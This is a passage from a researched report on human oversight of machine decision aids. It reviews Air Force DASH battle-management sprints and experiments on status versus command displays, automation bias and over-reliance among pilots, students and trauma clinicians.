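A much larger experiment, in which 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires, produced results more favorable to menus. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026), players who chose from a set of actions narrowed by an AI did about 30% better than those who played without help, and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. The AI alone did about 27% better than unaided players, so it accounted for most of the improvement, but the human choice still added something.

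This result supports the idea that people and machines can do better together than apart. Whether three extra points justify keeping a human in the loop depends on the cost of the human's time and on whether someone must answer for the decision. The players chose every action, so the result may not carry over to a supervisor who looks at a menu only when something goes wrong.

### The DASH experiments

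The US Air Force has tested machine-generated options with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams have about two weeks to build tools for them. The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said that the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Four more sprints had taken place by July 2026.

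| Event | What the tools did | Reported speed or output | Reported validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options as people alone | About 70% for one tool, over 90% if corrected |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Built complete plans of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
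| MASH, May 2026 | Recommended actions against targets, matched weapons and built plans, in sequence | Five or six assignments in the time one had taken | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and built plans | No figure | No figure |

How much faster the AI tools in DASH 2 were than human staff depends on the measure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the tools 120 times as fast at producing a set of plans and 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the tools' recommendations were 16 times as fast.

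These ratios don't measure how much sooner a commander would have a checked plan. If a person needed a minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole process would take just over ten minutes, which is still faster than 16 minutes but not nearly 400 times as fast.

Checking is necessary because some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. A battle manager could easily miss such a mistake in a plan that otherwise looks sensible. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70% to over 90%.

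Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading the solutions to one problem would take 25 minutes at five seconds each. The tools therefore ranked them. A busy crew can look only at the first few, so the ranking probably matters more than the crew's choice among those.

DASH 3 produced the best figures for machine planning. In the Air Force press release *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. This compares the best tool with typical human performance, so the average tool may have had a smaller lead. A participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

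The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. The general's example of a bad plan, given two months earlier, had involved weather. DASH 3 therefore provides little evidence of whether the developers had fixed that problem.

The May 2026 event, called MASH, linked three kinds of tool from different companies, with each tool's output feeding into the next. An officer quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and could now do five or six in that time. Linking the tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of the three were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine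 multiple AI tools* (2026).

In all these events, the tools proposed actions and plans and the crews made the final decision, so the crews were choosing rather than supervising. They also acted as testers, telling the developers beside them what was wrong with the software. Testing this way helps developers improve a tool, but it is a poor way to find out how people will treat the tool when they are tired and the developers are absent.

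The comparisons have other weaknesses. In the first DASH, as ExecutiveGov describes it, crews worked through a scenario with their existing equipment and then a similar one with the new tools, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The validity figures describe the plans that people and machines generated, not the ones the crews chose. The crews had either their usual equipment or the new tools, and none had a better picture of the battle without the suggested plans. The experiments are strong evidence that machines can generate plans quickly, but they can't show that suggesting plans helps crews more than giving them a better picture of the battle.

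The next experiments may test how crews choose among plans more severely. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says future crews will face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Human judgment should be most useful for such problems, but they will also make it harder to determine what percentage of the plans is valid.

### Objections to menus

A display that offers courses of action may leave out the best one. In another report, the National Academies explain that machines cannot consider every option, partly because their sensors and databases don't cover every contingency. People miss options too, as the sergeant with the reconnaissance aircraft did, and more than half of the human plans in DASH 3 were not valid. These failures are a good reason to let a machine suggest plans, but its suggestions don't help a supervisor if they omit the only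 sensible plan.

Letting people write their own plans would supply options missing from the menu, but at the risk of the overload that Kaber and Endsley found. A simpler remedy is to put a few fixed entries on every menu, such as "pause" and "the machine has misread the situation". For drone 4, the second entry would have reminded the supervisor that the machine might have misread the situation, a possibility that none of the three plans accounted for. None of the experiments above tested such an entry, and people might stop noticing it after seeing it 200 times.

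Another objection is that ranking the options steers the operator's choice. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather information to confirm or refute it, which creates confirmation bias.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's participants passed over the top plan about two-thirds of the time, which seems to be a counterexample, but they knew that one of the agents ignored the chance of detection, and the game gave them little else to do. In DASH 2, the tools often showed the reasons for their rankings. DefenseScoop says this made battle managers more confident, but that confidence helps only if the ranking is right. Shuffling the list would weaken the effect of the order, though with hundreds of candidates the machine would still have to select which few to shuffle.

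The criteria may also fail to match what the commander wants. Some participants in the laboratory's follow-up thought that even the better agent gave too much weight to saving fuel. Ohlund says the DASH 2 tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but someone still has to translate that intent into numbers. A commander who orders a quick strike with little risk to civilians has not said how many minutes of delay to accept for a lower risk, and the software can't rank the plans without that number.

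Some planning software lets operators adjust the goals, which should help if the person adjusting them knows what the commander meant. But the options may go through several people before one is chosen. Ohlund explains that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, and so prepares options for a general who does. The software narrows the plans first, and the battle manager may narrow them again. If the software gave too little weight to civilians, the general could be choosing among three fast plans without knowing that a slower, safer one had existed.

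## Information or recommendations when the machine can be wrong: experiments from 1990 to 2007

A planning program with the wrong priorities gives bad advice even if its facts are correct. A program can also get the facts wrong, as drone 4 did with the ball. Four experiments between 1990 and 2007 tested whether people cope better with a mistaken machine when it describes the situation or when it recommends an action.

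As in the TADMUS research, a status display describes the situation ("ice on the tailplane") and a command display recommends an action ("raise the flaps"). Despite the name, participants could ignore a command. Three of the experiments tested single commands, and the fourth also tested ranked lists. Participants in all four made the decisions themselves, so the results apply most directly to humans in the loop.

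### Aircraft, ice and cues

In the earliest of the four experiments (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), people identified and engaged targets in an air-defence task. An imperfect aid gave them either status information about a target or a recommendation on how to identify it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that the aid's mistakes did more harm when it gave recommendations. The two kinds of aid were similar, because a recommended identity is also a claim about the situation. The main difference was that people given status information had to draw the conclusion themselves.

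Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots in a flight simulator, nine with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. The aid was a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as detecting ice by measuring how it changes the aircraft's performance and handling. The status display showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The command display also recommended a response.

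According to a summary in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), pilots with either display made many more correct decisions than pilots with no aid when the aid was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with commands. Pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information was also especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar, which fits Klein's account of experts, since pilots can't recognise a situation they haven't met before.

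The status display probably did harm because the location of the ice largely determines how the pilot should respond. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but a tailplane stall can require them to raise it. A pilot who believes a wrong report about the ice may therefore choose the wrong action even if the display doesn't recommend any action.

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) compared two types of imperfect cue, one that marked a location and one that gave an instruction, "fire" or "no fire". A location cue helps people perceive a target, but they must still work out what it is and what it will do next, so the cue gives them much less than an understanding of the situation.

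Two such cues can also be equally reliable but not equally useful. Suppose a target could be in any of ten places. A location cue that is right half the time is right five times as often as a guess. But if firing is correct in half of all cases, a "fire" or "no fire" cue that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin. An experiment that compared these two cues would compare a fairly good aid with a worthless one.

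### Four ways to present the same choice

The most useful of the four experiments for comparing displays is by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The researchers tested four aids:

| Aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts |
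| Low decision support | All possible pairings, ranked |
| Medium decision support | The top three pairings |
| High decision support | The best pairing only |

The decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When they were right, people chose more accurately than with the information aid. The benefit was smallest with the full ranking, larger with the top three, and largest with the single best choice. Decisions were also significantly faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision support but not with the information aid. Manzey and colleagues add that accuracy fell most with the single recommendation.

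People did worse when the machine ranked a wrong answer first, even though the full ranking contained every possible pairing and so the right answer was always on the screen. This is evidence against the idea that a menu protects people from a bad recommendation by making them compare plans.

However, the information aid also listed possible attacks to choose from, though it did not rank them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking the options than against offering them. An unranked list is practical for a dozen pairings, but not for the 300 solutions per problem that some of the Air Force's tools produced.

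Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but they recommend only moderate automation of high-risk decisions unless the machine is perfectly reliable. Rovira's results fit the first recommendation better than the second. A list of three options that leaves the choice to a human is moderate automation by most standards, and it did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

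Some of the advantage of information could come from counting mistakes of different sizes as equal. An information aid with one wrong distance may still show many correct ones, whereas a wrong recommendation contains nothing correct.

### Why wrong commands are easy to follow

An operator can follow a recommendation such as "attack unit E2 with unit A3" without looking at the map. To use the distance between E2 and headquarters, the operator has to compare it with other distances, and may then notice that one looks wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo similarly argue that an information aid keeps the raw data in view and leaves people to judge the value of each choice, whereas people with a decision aid may stop looking for alternatives that the machine has not suggested.

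To check a command, a supervisor also has to work out the assumption behind it. A supervisor told to send drone 5 to cover drone 4's route has to infer that the command is based on drone 4 having found a person, and then check the video. Few people will do this for every command if the commands are usually right.

That may explain why wrong advice hurt performance more in Rovira's experiment when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. People have good reason to keep checking an aid that is wrong 40% of the time.

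Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used Rovira's task to study which people check a recommendation. Their 100 participants had ten seconds for each decision and received a single recommendation, which was right 80% of the time in the main trials. They could press a button to see the distances it was based on. The study had no status display for comparison.

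The researchers had chosen the participants for their variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. The groups are named after how active the gene's enzyme is.

| Group of 50 | Correct with no aid | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enzyme activity | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
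| High enzyme activity | 82.5% | 90.6% | 75.4% |

The groups were almost equally accurate except when the advice was wrong. In those trials, the low-activity group pressed the button more than twice as often as the other group, though both groups rarely pressed it when the advice was right. Since nobody told participants which recommendations were wrong, something on the map must have made them suspicious before they pressed it. People evidently glance at the evidence, but only some follow up their doubts.

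The low-activity group was more accurate with wrong advice than with no aid, possibly because the unaided trials always came first and gave them practice. The genetic result is less certain than the difference in checking, and Parasuraman and colleagues call for larger studies before anyone uses it to select or train operators.

### When a diagnosis works like a command

Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to supervision. In it, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part failed, and the student then had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without help. The others had one of three aids, each of which correctly diagnosed 18 faults during the experiment and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and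 told them to check it.

| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions, which the aid carried out if the student approved | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but with only 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The results show that a status display can mislead people badly, but not that status and command displays are equally safe.

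As in the icing case, the diagnosis probably left people too little to work out, since a student who believes that a valve has jammed will order the repair for a jammed valve. Rovira's information aid, by contrast, showed people distances, and they drew the conclusion themselves. The experiments would fit together better if the important difference were between evidence and conclusions rather than between status and commands. On the drone display, "person detected" is formally a status, but it has much the same effect as "keep following".

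Sarter and Schroeder's results don't fit this explanation perfectly. Both of their displays stated a conclusion about the ice, but the one that also gave a command did more harm when it was wrong. Stating a conclusion may be risky, and adding a command may increase that risk.

The students' checks also suggest that failing to look at the evidence doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people look at the readings without taking them in, while others notice the contradiction and discount it. Forcing operators to open the evidence before they approve a plan might therefore do little to stop them from following wrong advice.

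The recommended actions brought no clear benefit either. Students took an average of 28.5 seconds to identify a fault when the aid also recommended actions and 28.3 seconds when it gave only a diagnosis. The aid that carried out the actions cut this to 20.9 seconds, but students who used it skipped more of the checks for the most complicated faults.

An earlier study with a similar simulation suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them, which put the operator on the loop. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, people with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better after the automation failed completely. They may have had more time to check because they didn't have to carry out the repairs themselves. But the veto had a fixed time limit, unlike the other aid, and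 practice strongly affected the results, so the study can't establish that being on the loop made people more careful.

### How reliable does a command have to be?

In most of these comparisons, both kinds of aid help when they are right, and a wrong command costs more than wrong information. The better display then depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make the correct decision with these probabilities:

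| Display | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Command | 0.97 | 0.45 |

If *r* is the aid's reliability, the overall accuracy is:

status accuracy = 0.90*r* + 0.70(1 − *r*)

command accuracy = 0.97*r* + 0.45(1 − *r*)

Compared with displays that give information, displays that give commands raise accuracy by 0.07 when the aid is right and lower it by 0.25 when it is wrong. If *r* is the proportion of the time the aid is right, the two displays are equally accurate when 0.07*r* = 0.25(1 − *r*). This gives *r* = 0.25 ÷ 0.32, so commands are better if the aid is right more than about 78% of the time.

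This calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious. However, the aid may be most likely to fail in unusual situations, such as when an airliner flies like an attacker, and errors in those situations could be much worse. Suppose errors made when the aid is wrong are five times as serious as other errors. The loss from commands becomes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the break-even point rises to 1.25 ÷ 1.32, or about 95%.

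| Reliability | Accuracy with status | Accuracy with commands | Cost with status | Cost with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 66.0 | 111.8 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 38.0 | 57.4 |
| 90% | 88.0% | 91.8% | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| 95% | 89.0% | 94.4% | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| 99% | 89.8% | 96.5% | 11.4 | 5.7 |

The weighted error totals are for 100 decisions, with an ordinary error counting as 1. At 90% reliability, commands lead to fewer errors than the status display, but the consequences of those errors are worse overall.

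The calculation also assumes that people respond to wrong commands the same way regardless of the aid's reliability, which Rovira's results make doubtful. If people trust a 95% reliable aid so much that their accuracy after a wrong command falls from 0.45 to 0.30, the cost of commands at that reliability rises from 16.6 to about 20.4. The status display is then better again, and commands must be about 97% reliable to beat it.

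Time pressure has the opposite effect, because a status display is useful only to somebody who has time to interpret it. Suppose haste cuts accuracy with the status display by 0.10, whether the aid is right or wrong, and doesn't affect accuracy with commands. Commands then give better results when the aid is more than 47% reliable, or more than about 82% with the fivefold penalty. A ship's crew with three seconds for each track might reasonably want commands from a machine that would be too unreliable to give them to a search team with five minutes.

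### Does the pattern hold across studies?

Manzey, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and two other researchers combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked each experiment's aids by degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. They expected more automation to improve performance when it worked and worsen performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

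The results broadly agreed. The average rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to +1) between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed. Six of the experiments, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, compared an aid that only analysed information with one that also helped to select an action. For these six, the correlations were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed.

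The last figure covers cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, which is what "failure" meant in the meta-analysis. The classic experiments tested an aid that seemed to be working but gave wrong advice. An operator whose screen goes blank at least knows that there is a problem, so the figure is not the strong confirmation of the case against commands that it appears to be.

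The −0.90 correlation also appears to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin, because the other four did not test a complete breakdown. Since the method used rankings, a correlation near −1 shows that more automation consistently came out worse, but not by how much.

The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as one sign of poor situation awareness, along with direct tests of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and the degree of automation was −0.29, but awareness fell with more automation in only five of the 11 studies that measured it. Four found no effect, and two found that it rose. These results only weakly support the pattern from the classic experiments.

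Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and did not find it. Elsewhere, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect results like those of the 18 experiments to predict performance in a control room.

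In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not properly test the trade-off. One study that found no effect can't overturn the rest, but the meta-analysis contains too few experts to show that the effect applies to them. Training and experience might help a control-room crew catch mistakes that students miss, but they did not reliably protect Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, who could feel how the aircraft was handling and still followed the wrong advice.

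## Information or recommendations from AI: experiments with lay people, pilots and clinicians

The pilots in the icing simulator started with a ready-made answer. More recent experiments with lay people, airline pilots, trauma clinicians and nursing students tested whether people cope better with an imperfect machine if they study the situation for themselves.

As in the older experiments, the participants made the decisions themselves, and the machines only organised information or gave advice. None of the participants supervised an autonomous system, but the results are still relevant to someone on the loop, who has to judge a situation before deciding whether to intervene.

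### Forward and backward reasoning

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that most AI decision aids push people into reasoning backward, because they show an answer first. People reasoning backward start with a proposed decision and check it against the facts, whereas people reasoning forward start with the facts and work towards a decision.

A supervisor who reasons forward about drone 4 starts with the video and sees the ball, while one who reasons backward starts with the plan to send drone 5 over the abandoned route and may check only drone 5's battery.

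The main argument against backward reasoning is that a proposal directs attention to the facts that bear on it, so the person checking the machine's answer will probably overlook anything the machine left out.

The argument for backward reasoning is that checking a recommendation is faster than working out an answer. This is true of a crossword, where all the clues are given, but a pilot checking a recommended airport may also have to think of factors the system left out. If that means redoing most of the original work, the recommendation saves little time.

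Experimenters need to record how people reached their decisions as well as whether the decisions were right, because people who reason backward can still reject a bad proposal, and people who reason forward can still make mistakes.

### Landing a probe on Mars

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments in which lay people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, describe the first, from 2022, which had 90 online participants. Each landing had up to five steps:

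1. Some participants saw information about the conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, any dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the planned descent, shaded to mark safe, risky and dangerous values.
3. The participant chose to land or abort.
4. A computer, which the researchers presented as an AI, revealed its recommendation.
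5. The participant made a final choice.

Each person judged ten landings with no time limit. Everyone had to reason forward before seeing the recommendation, but people without information about the conditions had less to reason from.

The computer was always right. Before it revealed its recommendation, people without information about the conditions agreed with it about 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for people with the information, a statistically significant difference. After the recommendation, average agreement was about 90% in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

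Since the computer was always right, agreeing with it meant being accurate. The information therefore improved people's own judgment, but it made no clear difference to their final decisions, because the recommendation corrected most of the mistakes made by those without the information.

Participants without information changed their answers to match the computer more often than those given information. They also disagreed with it more often to begin with, so they had more answers to change. Srivastava and colleagues describe these participants as over-relying on the computer, but it was never wrong, so they could not have relied on it too much.

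The team then tested a computer that made mistakes, in a study with two phases of 90 people each. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024) reports the study, and *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes it more fully. The first phase has the same statistics as the 2022 experiment, so it appears to be the same data and not a second confirmation.

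In the second phase, the computer was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. The researchers did not tell participants this. Information about the conditions now affected the final decisions. As people had more information, they agreed with the computer less often when it was wrong, down to about 40% of the time, and more often when it was right, rising towards 100%.

Overall agreement did not change significantly, which makes sense because the two effects work in opposite directions. Information helped people tell good advice from bad, but they still accepted a lot of bad advice. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

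### Information that happened to expose the mistakes

The second phase favoured giving people information, because the computer failed in certain weather and only people with the extra information could see the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them. More information about dust storms would not help if a machine failed for a reason that no screen shows, such as a faulty sensor.

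After judging whether the conditions were safe or risky, the information groups also received the computer's judgment, which was always right, even in the phase when its recommendations were often wrong. Someone who learned that the conditions were risky had a good reason to doubt a recommendation to land. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing the conditions from the benefit of a reliable second opinion about them.

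Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared the same kind of information with explanations. They used data from 180 people, again with a computer that was right 60% of the time. Some people had only the recommendation and the six charts. Others also had information about the conditions, a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, or both.

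People with no extra help made the correct final decision about 70% of the time. With information, an explanation or both, they were right about 80% of the time, and the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. Anyone who always followed the computer would have been right 60% of the time, so even people with no extra help caught some of its mistakes.

The figure of 80% is consistent with the earlier results. Suppose that people with information accept 95% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is then:

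0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.81

Explanations did about as well as information on this measure, although people who had only an explanation changed their minds to match the computer slightly more often. But these explanations were unusually revealing, whereas a real system might give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited two or three measurements that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice, so an attentive reader could see that the advice was poorly supported.

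The comparison also reused the earlier data for the people with no extra help and those with information alone. Only the groups with explanations were new, so the researchers did not randomly assign people across all four conditions. Differences between the earlier and later volunteers could have hidden a small advantage for either kind of help.

### Thirty-two pilots and four displays

Zhang and colleagues tested 32 airline pilots on a decision they might face at work: choosing where to divert when an airliner can't reach its destination. The pilots sat one at a time in a flight simulator with a tablet beside it. Eight pilots used each version of the tablet's display.

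| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency begins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | Nothing | A map and a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways, flying times and remaining fuel |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, ranked, with up to three recommended airports marked |
| Continuous hints | The table, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red | The table, with the highlights adjusted to the emergency |
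| Both | The same as continuous hints | The same as recommendations |

The version with recommendations is an options display because it offered the pilot several airports to choose from. It also ranked them and highlighted in yellow and red the requirements an airport failed to meet. The versions with plain information and with continuous hints are both understanding displays. Every pilot could see the table of airports after the emergency began.

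The "AI" was a formula that gave each airport a score by adding up weighted points for matters such as fuel and wind. Pilots with recommendations could edit the criteria. They all flew the same three scenarios in the same order:

- **Engine failure.** An engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice.
- **Heart attack.** A passenger fell ill over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, which the researchers expected pilots to dislike.
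- **Airport closure.** A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, a trap, because other flights bound for Hamburg would go there too and fill it up.

Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle in the first scenario, and 31 chose Casablanca in the second. The four pilots who had helped plan the study preferred to stay in Europe, but the participants gave more weight to the ten minutes saved by flying to Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots given plain information chose Casablanca, so the recommendation evidently didn't cause that choice.

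The closure was the main test of over-reliance. The system had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic there. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
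|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Plain information | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots given recommendations fell into the trap most often, and pilots given plain information least often. Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and looked for airports themselves. That fits the argument that people who start from a proposed answer tend to miss what the machine left out.

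Plain information looks slightly less effective in the second column. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with plain information did so without mentioning traffic. They preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer, and the table listed the nearest airports first. The combined display did as well as plain information at getting pilots to think of the missing factor.

### How much can eight pilots per group show?

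Zhang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare over-reliance with each AI version against over-reliance with plain information. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. They used the one-sided form, which tests only for an increase. The probability was 2% for recommendations, 14% for hints and 28% for the combined version. With the usual threshold of 5%, only recommendations led to significantly more over-reliance than plain information.

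However, hints were not significantly better than recommendations. By the same test, if the two displays were equally good, a gap in favour of hints at least as large as the one observed (6 of 8 against 4 of 8) would occur in about 30% of experiments like this one. The combined version's lead over recommendations is somewhat larger, but chance would produce a lead at least that large about 16% of the time.

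The study is therefore fair evidence that ranked recommendations can mislead expert pilots who would have managed with a plain table. It doesn't show whether hints are any safer, and there is some reason to think they may not be. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin. Pilots knew the runways were good enough, but several found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn their attention to Hanover. Pilots with the plain table saw the same runway reports and either dismissed them briefly or didn't mention them.

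Like the diagnoses in the life-support experiment, a red highlight conveys a conclusion but gives no instruction. A pilot who reads "Runway slightly wet" still has to judge whether this matters, while a red square already includes part of that judgment.

The order of the scenarios may also have increased over-reliance. Every pilot faced the trap last, after two recommendations that nearly everyone found acceptable. This order is realistic, since a useful system would usually give good advice, but the result might have been different if the system had made a visible mistake first.

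### Recommendations did not make pilots faster

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster than those with plain information, pilots with hints 99 seconds faster, and pilots with both 119 seconds faster. The saving from recommendations alone narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues had expected pilots with recommendations to decide sooner than those with hints, but the three AI versions did not differ significantly from each other.

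In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but they use a 10% threshold, and it would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. They found no other significant differences in that scenario and none in the airport closure scenario, where the pilots had plenty of time and used it.

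The pilots' think-aloud comments suggest why recommendations saved so little time. Pilots who first saw the system during the emergency had to check its answer before accepting it. Many of those with the combined version had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

The timings understate how long pilots needed with the hints and the combined version. The researchers started the clock when the pilot called up the display or switched it to emergency mode, so they did not count the time spent studying airports beforehand. That is the right measure for a pilot with attention to spare during a quiet flight, but a supervisor already busy with five other drones may have no quiet period to prepare.

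Preparation also helped only when it matched the emergency. Pilots with an engine failure spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier understanding of the situation was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was seeing so much relevant information quickly, which even the plain table provided. They disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot edited the criteria to try to make the system recommend the airport he preferred. When he failed, he reconsidered his choice, so a recommendation can also prompt people to question their own ideas.

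### Blood, brain surgery and two minutes to decide

A study of trauma care produced more favourable results for recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians from six American health systems to decide whether the injured patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The researchers drew the cases from the records of a children's hospital and chose ones in which at least one of the two decisions was borderline.

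The clinicians heard each case as a spoken report of about a minute and a half, and could answer until 30 seconds after it ended. They had no aid in three cases. In three others, a display summarised the patient's injuries and vital signs as the report went on, and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same kind of display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision at the end. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

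The researchers excluded one clinician who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions. They compared the conditions using odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
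| Information against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | No |
| Information and recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | Yes |
| Information and recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | No |

A clinician who is right half the time without help would be right about 64% of the time with an odds ratio of 1.80, and about 56% of the time with an odds ratio of 1.26. Neither aid made people significantly slower.

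The effects of information and recommendations did not differ significantly (last row of the table), so the results don't show that only recommendations help. The test of information alone was also less able to detect a benefit, because each clinician made six decisions with information and 12 with recommendations.

The recommendations can't explain everything that happened in the cases that included them. In 134 of the 408 decisions (about a third), the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, having seen only the information.

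Mastrianni and colleagues also counted how often clinicians changed their answers when a recommendation arrived after they had chosen. When the advice was correct, the clinicians fixed 15 of their 66 initial mistakes and kept the other 51. When it was wrong, they abandoned only two of 31 correct answers. In this experiment, over-reliance was a smaller problem than ignoring good advice.

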